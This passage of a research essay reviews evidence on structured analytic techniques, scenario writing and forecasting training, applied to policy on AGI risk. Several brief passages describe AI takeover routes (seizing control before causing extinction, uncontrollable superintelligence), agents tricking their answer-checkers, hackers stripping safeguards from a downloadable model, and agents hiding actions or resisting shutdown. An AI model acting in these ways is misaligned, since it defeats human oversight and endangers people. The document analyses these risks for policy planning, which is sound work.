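The Existential Risk Observatory made a more basic objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that first took control could cause extinction later by any method, however slow. On this view, RAND measured the wrong obstacle, because taking control is much easier than killing billions of people who are free to resist.

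A commenter replied that this moves the goalposts, since losing control does not make nuclear weapons better at killing everyone. That is true of the weapons, but the main obstacle the RAND team found to extinction by disease was that people would isolate themselves, which people under an AI's control might be unable to do. The Observatory's argument still leaves the first of the four requirements in place, because an AI that had taken control would need some reason to cause extinction or to stop caring whether people survived. The argument adds an important route that RAND left out, but it does not establish how likely that route is.

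As high-impact/low-probability analysis, the study defines the event and traces routes to it well. It also identifies four ways to make the outcome less likely: reducing nuclear weapons, limiting heat-trapping chemicals, improving surveillance for pandemics, and researching AI safety. Vermeer was sceptical that probabilities help policymakers here. Forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent, and he offered no figure of his own. But he argued against shutting down AI development, saying people should not give up its benefits to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". That argument depends on at least a rough probability, because a 10 per cent chance of extinction would outweigh benefits that a one-in-a-million chance would not.

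The four requirements are well suited to a watch list, and the first signs are mixed. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported in September that AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown before it could threaten humanity, but it also reported recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

### A workshop in Ottawa

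Canada's government came closer to using these techniques in public. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote up the results in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

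Their method is alternative futures analysis with some morphological analysis. They used three drivers:

- *Capability in 2030* has five states: a stall at roughly today's level, a plateau, continued fast progress, AGI, and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything.
- *Control* has two: people can reliably control the systems, or they cannot.
- *Leading developers* has three: many, two close rivals, or one.

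These give 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which they developed five scenarios. In *AI Stall*, progress stops but people keep finding uses for existing systems. In *Precarious Precipice*, AI is just short of AGI, and countries fear both adopting it too slowly and depending on it too much. In *Hypercompetition*, there are two or more controllable superintelligences and a risk of catastrophic war. In *Hyperpower*, there is only one, and the risk is global tyranny. In *Rogue ASI*, nobody can control the superintelligence.

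None of the workshop's scenarios stops at AGI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota skipped that state because they expected it to be brief. Once one system matches a human expert, they reasoned, its owner can run many fast copies, and superintelligence follows almost at once. This forecast is disputed. Davidson, for example, saw only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating all the way to superintelligence. If he is right to be cautious, governments could spend years in a state the scenarios don't cover.

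*Precarious Precipice* also pairs the less capable systems only with good control, partly because controlling weaker AI seemed more feasible. This excludes futures in which AI short of AGI is widespread and unreliable. The malicious agents that Axios reported belong in one of those futures. The paper mentions that people might lose control of some agents, but only as a danger in a world where control has mostly improved.

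Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose the scenarios to draw attention to neglected risks, so the number of scenarios that share an outcome does not indicate how likely it is. Three of the five involve superintelligence by 2030, but this does not imply a 60 per cent chance of it. They gave no probabilities for the five levels of capability they set out, though they called a stall unlikely. They argued that governments would have to prepare even if the chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years were only 5 per cent, a hypothetical figure.

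Some of their descriptions could serve as indicators. In *Precarious Precipice*, AI agents complete tasks that take experts hours or days, and millions of humanoid robots work in factories and other specialised jobs. Both are observable, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota said that the 2030 date could just as well be 2027 or 2035. If an indicator has no firm date, its absence is hard to count against a scenario, because the event could still happen later.

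Like RAND's interviewees, the workshop's participants received the scenarios in advance, in a background paper. The thirty participants, who came from different fields, could criticise the choice of drivers, but they started from existing scenarios. Officials attended, but the conclusions do not necessarily reflect the views of the participants or their organisations, so the result is not an intelligence assessment.

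### Five scenarios with two endings each

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, chose almost the same drivers as the minister's invented team. In CFG's *The future of AI*, the first driver is whether automated research makes AI progress fast or progress stays gradual, and the second is whether one developer dominates or several compete. These drivers give four combinations, but CFG also drew on a wider set of factors and wrote five scenarios, each with two endings.

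The endings work much like the cone of plausibility. *Plateau*, for example, starts from the assumptions that AI developers run out of good data, that agents cannot manage long tasks, and that investors lose patience. Companies try to train agents by trial and error, using software to check their answers, but each subject needs its own checker and the agents learn to trick the checkers. In 2027 the leading company gambles on one huge training run. In the first ending, the run disappoints, and AI becomes a cheap and useful tool. In the second, the run succeeds, but a rival then releases a similar model that anyone can download, hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated attacks follows.

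The second ending drops the assumption that agents cannot manage long tasks, and CFG shows exactly which event makes the difference. The "plateau" label is misleading, though, because a policymaker who prepares for a plateau may not expect a breakthrough halfway through it.

CFG chose its scenarios to be thought-provoking and diverse as well as plausible, so their inclusion is not a measure of how likely they are. It did make one broad judgement, that futures in which AI causes little disruption are improbable. The dated events in the scenarios can serve as indicators even when they are part of a story. In *Plateau*, for example, progress levels off by late 2026, and the METR measurements from November 2026 are evidence against that.

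RAND, CIGI and CFG all made the number of leading developers a main driver. Both Pavel et al. and Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays on AGI, the "AI 2027" scenario, and a paper on superintelligence strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. People who read the same few authors tend to list the same drivers, so this agreement is weaker evidence that the driver matters than if the three groups had reached it separately.

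### Intelligence agencies and Congress

Official intelligence bodies have addressed AGI less directly in public. ODNI's unclassified threat assessment of March 2025 discussed AI mainly in terms of China's ambition to lead the field by 2030, which is a judgement about one rival rather than a set of futures for AGI. *Global Trends*, a public study that the US National Intelligence Council produced every four years, would have been a more natural place for such a set. The 2021 edition described five scenarios for the world in 2040. In August 2025, ODNI announced that it was closing the group responsible for the series and said that a draft of the next edition had violated professional tradecraft standards.

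Congress has since required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, under section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026. The committee's duties include forecasting the path of AI technologies that could lead to AGI, assessing adversaries' progress on them, and writing a policy for how the department should evaluate, adopt and govern systems more advanced than any that existed when the act passed.

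The first two duties require judgements about likelihood and timing, which RAND's scenarios avoid. If the committee only described several plausible futures, the department could not decide which systems to prepare for first. The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027.

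## Do structured techniques reduce bias when tested?

Intelligence services taught structured analytic techniques for years with very little evidence that they worked. Heuer said in 2009 that no part of the US intelligence community had the authority or the money to test them systematically. He and his co-author Randolph Pherson appealed instead to "face validity", the idea that a technique deserves some trust if it is designed to counter a proven error of thinking and appears to work. But analysts who have just spent a day filling in a matrix are poorly placed to judge whether the technique worked.

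The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) called for every method to be judged by what basic science suggests about it and by how well it performs in conditions close to those analysts face. The few existing experiments had given mixed results. In 2000, Robert Folker reported that structured hypothesis testing made military analysts markedly more accurate in one experiment and had little effect in another. In 2004, researchers at the Mitre Corporation tested 24 people across four conditions and found that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias only among those with no intelligence experience, partly because the experienced participants had shown less bias to begin with.

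### The first evaluations

Artner, Girven and Bruce examined how the techniques affected real intelligence reports in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND pilot study. They interviewed managers, analysts and specialists in method, and learned that no agency they asked about routinely measured how often its analysts used the techniques or with what effect. Then they read 63 papers from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council. Only 18 openly used a technique, most often alternative scenarios. One of the 18 came from a what-if exercise in which several agencies examined how a harmful event could happen.

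The papers that used structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes and made their reasoning easier to follow. Most of the others assumed that current trends would continue. Part of this difference is built into the format, since a paper organised around alternative scenarios will almost inevitably contain alternatives. The reviewers also knew which papers had used a technique. Analysts had mostly chosen when to use one, so the better papers may have had better authors or more suitable subjects. Artner and colleagues did not check whether any of the papers turned out to be right, and they said their sample was too small for firm conclusions.

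Stephen Coulthart evaluated 12 core techniques in his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*. He surveyed 80 analysts at one US agency, and a third of them said they never used the techniques. Analysts with more training used them more. Time pressure made no measurable difference to use, although almost all of RAND's interviewees said that many analysts find the techniques too slow.

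Coulthart also reviewed a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for three techniques: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. Other researchers dispute two of these findings. Artner and colleagues cited experiments in which devil's advocacy sometimes made people more confident in the view they already held. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, whose own experiment is described below, called Coulthart's later endorsement of ACH unwarranted because the studies behind it were small and often had no proper comparison group. Coulthart himself concluded that weighing evidence appears to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis. This counts against ACH as its designer intended it, because looking for evidence against hypotheses is its distinctive feature.

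### Fifty analysts and four tribes

An analyst using ACH rates each piece of evidence against each hypothesis, from −2 for highly inconsistent to +2 for highly consistent, then adds up only the negative scores. Suppose hypothesis A scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while hypothesis B scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. B ranks above A because B's total is −1 and A's is −2, even though four of the five pieces of evidence are highly consistent with A.

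The most informative test so far is an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a half-day of training in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and told them to use the method. The other half had no ACH training until afterwards and could work however they liked. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports how accurate the participants were, and *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports how they worked.

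Each analyst had to say which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the local population. The analysts also had twelve facts about the man, such as his age and the languages he spoke, and knew how common each was in every tribe. If the facts are treated as independent, the correct probabilities are 8 per cent for the Acanda, 15 for the Bango, 46 for the Conda and 31 for the Dengo.

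| Measure | ACH group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Took account of how informative each fact was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked what would change the conclusion | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
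| Reached a conclusion that matched their own workings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

(Some totals are below 25 because the researchers could not score every answer.)

ACH did not make the analysts more accurate. It may not have made them less accurate either, because a gap this large in average error would appear about one time in seven if the method had no effect. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it, which is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one.

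ACH users were much better than the comparison group at rating how useful each fact was, but those who rated the facts well were no more accurate about the tribes than those who rated them badly. In the comparison group, analysts who rated the facts better also gave more accurate answers. Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH directs analysts' attention to one piece of evidence at a time and then gives them a poor rule for combining the evidence.

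Ignoring the tribes' sizes probably made the analysts' judgments much less accurate. Someone who combined the twelve facts perfectly but ignored the sizes would rank the Acanda as the most likely tribe, at 36 per cent, although they are the least likely of the four. ACH has no step for the prior probability of a hypothesis, an objection the National Research Council had already raised in 2011. A task in which the sizes differ so much is therefore hard for ACH. But analysts often face questions where one answer is much more common than another, and half of the untrained analysts used the sizes without prompting.

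The results on confirmation bias, which ACH is meant to reduce, were mixed. Analysts in the ACH group paid more attention to which facts could distinguish between the hypotheses. But there was little bias to reduce, since only four people in the comparison group relied on supporting evidence alone, compared with one in the ACH group. Similarly, when 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets judged invented cases, about two-thirds balanced the evidence for and against, and only about a fifth relied on supporting evidence alone.

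### Tests with less tidy evidence

*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested ACH on evidence without exact percentages, which real intelligence seldom provides. In six cases, 227 Canadian graduates recruited online judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. They had a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants whose reliability had been graded on the scale that NATO uses. One group worked through ACH on screen after a one-slide introduction, and the other used no set method.

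The cases had no true answer, so Karvetski and Mandel measured whether people's judgements were consistent. Each case had a mirror image with the evidence for the two answers swapped, so a consistent person would swap the probabilities too. ACH users missed this standard by 22 points on average and the others by 18, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both groups also gave the two answers probabilities that added up to well over 100 per cent. A claim that ACH users considered as likely to be false as true should have carried no weight, but it still moved their scores about a third as much as a claim they were certain of.

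Other tests from the same period were no kinder to the method:

- Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people read the evidence.
- Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) gave people two clues that always occurred together, so that the second added nothing. ACH users tended to count both.
- Maegherman and colleagues (2020) compared law students trained in ACH with others who had only read about cognitive bias. Both groups looked mainly for evidence that could clear the suspect, and only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

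*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), by Mandel and Wilcox, covers six experiments. It concludes that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgement and may make it worse, though some parts of the method might help. Mandel also co-wrote three of the experiments described here, so the evidence depends more on one research group than a reader might assume from the number of papers. Whitesmith and Maegherman worked separately from him and also found no benefit.

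### Correcting the answers afterwards

Mandel and colleagues also tried to improve the 50 analysts' answers afterwards. First they adjusted each person's four probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. For example, if an analyst answered 20, 30, 40 and 30, which add up to 120, the correction would take 5 points off each. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, 61 per cent below the original figure. Averaging the answers of three analysts was enough to get most of the gain from averaging.

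Correction reduced the analysts' errors, but the typical analyst still did worse than someone who knew nothing and answered 25 per cent for every tribe. That answer would have an average error of about 13 points. Repeating the tribes' shares of the population, which every analyst had on the page, would reduce the error to about 10 points, nearly as good as averaging 50 analysts together.

Mandel and colleagues found that averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount, because it pulls scattered numbers towards the middle whether or not they reflect any knowledge. The one sign of knowledge they found was that averaging steadily improved the analysts' ranking of the four tribes but not the ranking in the random answers.

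Some evidence also comes from real intelligence work. The US agencies have run a classified prediction market, in which analysts make forecasts and see the group's combined estimate. Stastny and Lehner reported in 2018 that these forecasts were substantially more accurate than conventional forecasts on the same questions.

### How a remedy could add error

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence*, explain why a technique meant to reduce error might increase it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

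1. Many biases have an opposite. People can be overconfident or underconfident, and can change their minds too slowly or too quickly.
2. Pushing against a bias helps only people who have it, and only up to a point. Beyond that point it produces the opposite bias.
3. The agencies treat these biases as if they ran in one direction only, so they do not check whether a technique has pushed analysts too far.
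4. Most techniques also split one judgement into many smaller ones and give only vague instructions for making them.
5. Each small judgement can vary at random from one analyst to another, or from one day to the next, and nobody had tested whether splitting a judgement adds to this variation or reduces it.

They conclude that nobody knows whether the techniques help, and that there are good reasons to suspect they make judgements less reliable.

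If an analyst gives 65 per cent to events that happen 80 per cent of the time, a warning against overconfidence will make her forecasts worse. Mandel and Barnes found in 2014 that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident in this way. Their finding shows that the usual warnings can push analysts in the wrong direction, but not that a structured technique caused the underconfidence. The ACH experiments were not designed to detect this kind of overcorrection.

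The second half has more direct support, although splitting a judgement need not add random error. If someone makes twelve small mistakes independently, many of them will cancel out in the total, but they will not if they have a common cause. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, three analysts agree that five reports count mildly against hypothesis A and that three count more strongly against B, but they use the rating scale differently. All of them score A at −5. The first analyst uses −2 freely and scores B at −6, so ACH favours A. The second scores B at −5, which is a tie. The third saves −2 for extreme cases and scores B at −3, so ACH favours B. (The paper prints the first and third verdicts the wrong way round, but this does not affect the argument.)

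In the tribes experiment, only one of the 25 ACH users applied the scoring scale consistently to all twelve facts, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whose scoring the researchers could check. Together with the results from the mirrored graffiti cases, this suggests that ACH adds some random error, though the tribes comparison involves very few people and the difference in the graffiti cases was small.

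### What the defenders reply

Defenders of the techniques say that accuracy is only part of the purpose. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, says their main value is reasoning that others can inspect and analysts can defend. A structured assessment leaves a record that colleagues can review and revise as events develop. He argues that working this way lowers the risk of a catastrophic misjudgement, even if the average gain in accuracy is modest.

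The record is useful only if it matches the analyst's reasoning. In the tribes experiment, nine of the 25 ACH users reached a final conclusion that did not follow from their own matrix, so the matrix would have misled a reviewer about their reasoning. But 15 of the ACH users wrote down how their conclusion would change if key evidence did, compared with only one untrained analyst. These tests neither support nor refute Gustafson's claim about catastrophes, which are too rare to show up in an experiment with 50 people.

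The case for teamwork is also largely untested. Artner and colleagues criticized experimenters for mostly studying people working alone, when agencies use the techniques to get groups of analysts talking. In one exception, Convertino and colleagues (2008) gave a shared version of ACH to nine groups of three students. Confirmation bias persisted in every group and was stronger where the members had started with similar views. But every group used ACH, so it is unclear whether they would have done worse without it.

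In 2010 Heuer told other teachers of intelligence that he would be inclined to ignore any laboratory experiment that did not reproduce exactly how the agencies use ACH, and would rely on common sense instead. Mandel and colleagues answer that, although real problems are less clear than the kind they tested, they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a hard one.

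Their answer is good on the scoring rule but weaker on the rest of the method. One purpose of ACH is to make analysts think of explanations they would otherwise miss. The experimenters supplied all four tribes, and nearly everyone in both groups listed them, so the experiment could not show whether ACH helps analysts find missing hypotheses. A fairer test would leave the list open and count how often each group included the right answer.

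Defenders can also argue that half a day is too little training. Only five of the 25 ACH users followed the central rule of counting only inconsistent evidence, and 19 added up the evidence on both sides, as most untrained analysts did. The study was a weak test of ACH as Heuer designed it, but a much better test of ACH as an agency teaches it, since the agency's own trainers ran the session. British Defence Intelligence also departs from Heuer's design and uses the name ACH for a different method. Dhami and colleagues note that its manual tells analysts to score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores.

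Brief training can work when it teaches a better method. Mandel reported in 2015 that only 53 per cent of a group of analysts consistently chose the answer they had just rated more probable. After a short course in Bayesian reasoning, which taught them to draw the problem as a tree of counted cases, 83 per cent did.

### From hypotheses to futures

The futures techniques are mainly used to produce possible answers, whereas ACH is used to choose between them. A team that writes four scenarios about AGI does not add up inconsistency scores, so the faults in ACH's scoring rule do not affect its work. The experiments also do not show whether a what-if exercise helps people imagine an event they would otherwise have dismissed.

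Some of the other findings probably carry over. When people judge a list of possibilities one at a time, their probabilities tend to add up to more than 100 per cent, and ACH did not prevent this. A minister who asks for the likelihood of each of RAND's eight AGI scenarios should expect the same problem. It may also have inflated the arrival ratings in Kilian and colleagues' survey. Rescaling the answers to total 100 per cent is a simple remedy, provided that the possibilities do not overlap and the list is complete.

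Vague scales are a risk in futures work too. In morphological analysis, two teams with the same beliefs but different standards for calling a pair of states "inconsistent" could produce quite different sets of futures. To check for this, two people could mark the pairs separately and compare the results before deleting anything.

Indicators are also a concern, because they are often the most useful product of a futures exercise. In the last step of ACH, analysts list signs to watch for. The ACH group in the tribes experiment proposed 68, but 27 of these could have counted either for or against the conclusion, depending on circumstances. Training in a structured technique evidently does not guarantee that analysts will choose indicators that distinguish one future from another.

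The 2018 result on averaging is harder to apply because it requires numbers. If a few analysts each gave a probability for "AGI before 2030", a manager could easily average their answers, but could not do the same with three what-if papers. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, argue that bringing forecasting methods and structured techniques closer together would improve analysts' judgements about the future. The evidence is stronger for the forecasting half of that proposal.

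## Does writing scenarios improve judgement?

Researchers have tested scenario writing less than analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), and have not agreed on what to measure. Some graded the text of the scenarios. Others recorded how extreme a future people would consider, what probabilities they gave, or how often they were right. A team can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another, so a claim that scenarios "work" means little without a specific measure.

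### Students and a closed border

In the most direct tests of the official techniques, students at a Turkish university had to imagine that Turkey had just banned all Syrian refugees from entering, and to write as many scenarios as they could for the following six months. Dhami and Önkal planned three groups, each with 25 minutes of training in a different technique (the cone of plausibility, simple scenarios or individual brainstorming) and 75 minutes to write. Because every group had a technique, the design could show that one technique worked better than another, but not that any of them worked better than no technique.

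In the cone study, Dhami and colleagues graded the scenarios on completeness, context, plausibility, coherence and attention to follow-on effects. Scenarios did best on coherence. Baseline, best-case and worst-case scenarios did not differ in quality, but the scenarios that students wrote first were better on context and follow-on effects than the later ones. Perhaps the students got tired, or used up their best material and didn't want to repeat it. The later scenarios are the main reason for using a cone, since most analysts could write a baseline without one. A manager could have half the team start with the alternatives.

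The brainstorming results come from *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, by Wicke, Dhami and colleagues. Their 40 students wrote 135 scenarios, between three and six each. On coherence, 98.5 per cent of the scenarios got the top grade, compared with between 52 and 62 per cent on each of the other four criteria. Coherence was easy to achieve, because a scenario only had to avoid contradicting itself. To get the top grade for plausibility, a student had to link drivers, assumptions and outcomes explicitly, but the links did not have to be correct. Taylor's 1993 scenarios, which included three post-Soviet confederations that never formed, would probably have done well on all five criteria.

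Wicke and colleagues also checked the students' scenarios against events, which is rare in this field. The students had written in December 2015, and Turkey made its decision a few weeks later. Nobody had asked for forecasts, but the 40 first scenarios contained 176 of them. The researchers searched news and official sources for the next six months and found that, on average, 45 per cent of a student's forecasts had come true.

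It is hard to know whether 45 per cent is good. Nearly four-fifths of the forecasts were general, and one of them, that other countries help Syria, was easy to get right. Others used words such as "might", which allow for the event not happening, but the coders still had to mark them right or wrong. The students were supposed to describe consequences of the ban, but the coders checked only whether each thing happened, not whether the ban caused it. If another group had answered the same question without any technique, readers could at least have compared the two percentages.

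Önkal and Dhami (2025), in *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, graded scenarios on the same five criteria and looked at how quality related to the number of drivers and to the indicators that people chose to monitor. Such grades can help a trainer who wants clearer writing, but not a minister deciding whether to believe a scenario.

### Asking for a surprise

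In their coronavirus and house-price experiment, Derbyshire and colleagues compared the words "probable", "plausible" and "surprising" and measured the range of futures people would consider. The 264 participants were graduates recruited online. Each saw diagrams of the forces behind coronavirus deaths and house prices, along with the current figures, then gave a high and a low value for a date six months or a year ahead.

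Participants asked for "probable" values gave high and low house prices that differed by about £76,000 on average, compared with £91,000 for "plausible" values and £193,000 for "surprising" ones. The small difference between "probable" and "plausible" was statistically significant for house prices but not for deaths, so the two words are not quite interchangeable. The averages for deaths are less reliable because a few people in the "surprising" group gave enormous numbers.

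Derbyshire and colleagues had also expected people to give wider ranges after seeing a more complicated diagram, with more forces and more arrows between them, but they found no such effect. Changing one word in the instructions affected the ranges more than adding detail to the diagram did.

But people who gave a surprising number when asked for one have not necessarily changed their minds. They may have thought it would never come up. The experiment also did not test accuracy. Official figures later put the average UK house price in August 2022 at about £296,000, which was inside the average range for all three words. The extra width was unnecessary that time, though it might have been useful before the crash of 2008.

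Widening a confidence interval is an improvement only if the interval was too narrow. Some earlier researchers asked people for 90 per cent confidence intervals before and after a scenario exercise, and treated wider intervals as a sign that they had become more aware of uncertainty. Mandel and Barnes had found that intelligence analysts' forecasts were underconfident, so wider intervals might only make those forecasts vaguer.

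### Why describing a future makes it seem more likely

The best-known evidence against scenario exercises comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock had political experts work through many possible futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy (described by the economist Bryan Caplan in a 2006 Econlib post, also on Bet On It as *Mind Wide Open*). Afterwards, the experts' probabilities for the futures added up to more than 1, which cannot be right if only one of them can happen. The experts had raised their probabilities for events that did not occur.

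The effect was largest when foxes, Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas rather than one big theory, judged questions in their own specialty. Foxes had been the better forecasters in the rest of his research. They may have been affected most because they knew enough to see how each future could come about and were open-minded enough to take it seriously. If so, an agency that picks its most knowledgeable and flexible analysts for a scenario exercise is choosing those whose probability estimates the exercise is most likely to distort.

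People give a possibility a higher total probability when somebody divides it into named parts, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation called support theory, in which people judge an event's probability by weighing the reasons that come to mind for it against those that come to mind for the alternative. A specific description brings more reasons to mind than a vague one.

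Suppose an analyst on the minister's team considers whether a sudden jump in AI progress will happen by the end of 2028. The reasons she can think of for a jump have a weight of 2, and the reasons against have a weight of 8. Her probability is

2 ÷ (2 + 8) = 20 per cent

A colleague now divides the jump into the team's three routes: the research loop, the single discovery and the hidden backlog. Each description reminds her of something she had not counted, so each route gets a weight of 1 and the three together weigh 3 rather than 2. If she judges each route separately against the same 8, she gives it

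1 ÷ (1 + 8) ≈ 11 per cent

Her three answers add up to 33 per cent. Her estimate of the chance of a jump has risen by more than half, although she has learned nothing new about the world. If she still gives "no jump" 80 per cent, her total is 113 per cent.

Scaling her answers down so that they add up to 100, the correction that helped in the ACH experiment, makes them consistent with each other but leaves most of the increase. The three routes still total about 29 per cent, well above the original 20.

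A better remedy is to unpack the case against the jump too. The colleague could describe four ways for it not to happen: chips run short, experiments take too long, promising methods fail at full scale, or the company's managers keep people in charge of every project. If each has a weight of 3, the weights against the jump now total 12, and its probability is 3 ÷ (3 + 12), or 20 per cent again. Analysts who write high-impact/low-probability papers normally describe several routes to the event and give much less space to the ways it could fail to happen, so they should expect their readers to overestimate its probability.

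The first estimate may still have been wrong. If the analyst had forgotten a real route to the jump, she should have raised her estimate above 20 per cent. A total above 100 per cent shows that at least one number is wrong, but not which one. Tetlock's exercises suggest that the increases were mistakes, because the events did not happen. But two countries are a small sample, and Canada was a close case, since Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by about one percentage point.

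### Reading one scenario beside another

The minister will read the scenarios but not write them, and a reader's judgement can go wrong in other ways. Wicke and colleagues describe a "scenario-dilution effect" reported by Önkal, Goodwin and Gönül in 2017. When people have a forecast based on one scenario and then receive a second that points the other way, they can move their forecast too far towards it.

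Two later experiments found something close to the reverse. Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019) asked people to forecast product demand or the level of a stock market index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario would come true. People made more extreme forecasts if they had also seen the opposite scenario. For example, someone who would forecast sales of 120 after reading only the best case might forecast 130 after also reading the worst case. Reading the worst case should make no difference, because the forecast already assumes that the best case will come true.

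The two results may differ because the questions were different. Someone making one overall forecast might reasonably try to balance the scenarios and overdo it, while someone assuming each scenario in turn might exaggerate the difference between them. If so, a minister who reads RAND's eight futures for AGI could picture the bad ones as too bad and the good ones as too good because they appear in the same table.

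In another experiment, reported in Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal's *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, participants forecast demand for a product and decided how much of it to make. Those given an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario along with past sales figures made production decisions further from the best possible ones than those given only the sales figures. This seems to have been because they concentrated on whichever scenario matched the latest sales and neglected the other. The scenarios did reduce overconfidence, as their supporters usually promise.

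People preparing for AGI could easily make the same mistake, although setting production for one period is a much narrower task and has a correct answer that the researchers could calculate. For example, a minister who reads a set of AI scenarios in the week of an impressive new release may pay attention only to the one in which AI advances fastest.

### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

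The strongest evidence for scenario methods comes from a tournament that the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, began in 2011. Five university teams competed to forecast world events most accurately. Tetlock helped lead one of them, the Good Judgment Project, which randomly assigned its volunteers to different kinds of training. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports results from the first two years.

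The volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to outcome i, and oᵢ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90 per cent chance of happening and a 10 per cent chance of not happening. If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect and 2 the worst possible. A forecaster who answers 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

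Forecasters do best on this measure by giving their honest probabilities, which was not true of the "batting average" that Friedman and Zeckhauser criticised. Someone who believes an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.42 if she says 70 per cent, and a worse score of 0.60 if she says the event is certain.

In the first year, some volunteers had no training, some had about 45 minutes of training in scenarios, and others had the same amount in probability. Both kinds of training improved accuracy. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) reported average Brier scores of 0.42 without training and 0.38 with either kind in *Developing expert political judgment*. This is a modest gain, but a good one for 45 minutes of training. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who was 70 per cent sure of every answer would average 0.42, and one who was just under 75 per cent sure would average 0.38.

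The benefit of the training is also small enough for the unpacking effect to cancel. If the true chance of an event is 20 per cent, an analyst who says 33 per cent adds 2 × (0.33 − 0.20)², or about 0.035, to her expected score, which would offset nearly all of the training's benefit on that question.

In both papers, scenario training was better than no training. Mellers and colleagues found that probability training beat scenario training by a small but statistically significant margin, while Chang and colleagues found no difference between the two. Chang and colleagues counted only the 384 people who had tried more than 30 questions, whereas Mellers and colleagues used a much larger group that included people working in teams.

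The benefit of scenario training also came mostly at the start of a question. Mellers and colleagues gave separate scores for people who worked alone, people who could see others' forecasts, and people in teams. Averaging the three gives these figures for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| When people made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
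| First week | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

This pattern makes sense if thinking about several futures helps most before much news has arrived. It is mildly encouraging for work on AGI, where analysts have little direct evidence. But the average question was open for only about three months, and nobody knows whether the benefit extends to questions that take ten years to settle.

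### Scenarios or probability rules?

The name "scenario training" covers a mixture of advice. According to Chang and colleagues, volunteers learned to:

- keep the probabilities of all the outcomes consistent, so that they do not add up to more than 100 per cent;
- explore and challenge their assumptions;
- identify the main causes at work;
- consider the best and worst cases, and set a range that should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time;
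- avoid correcting too far for a bias.

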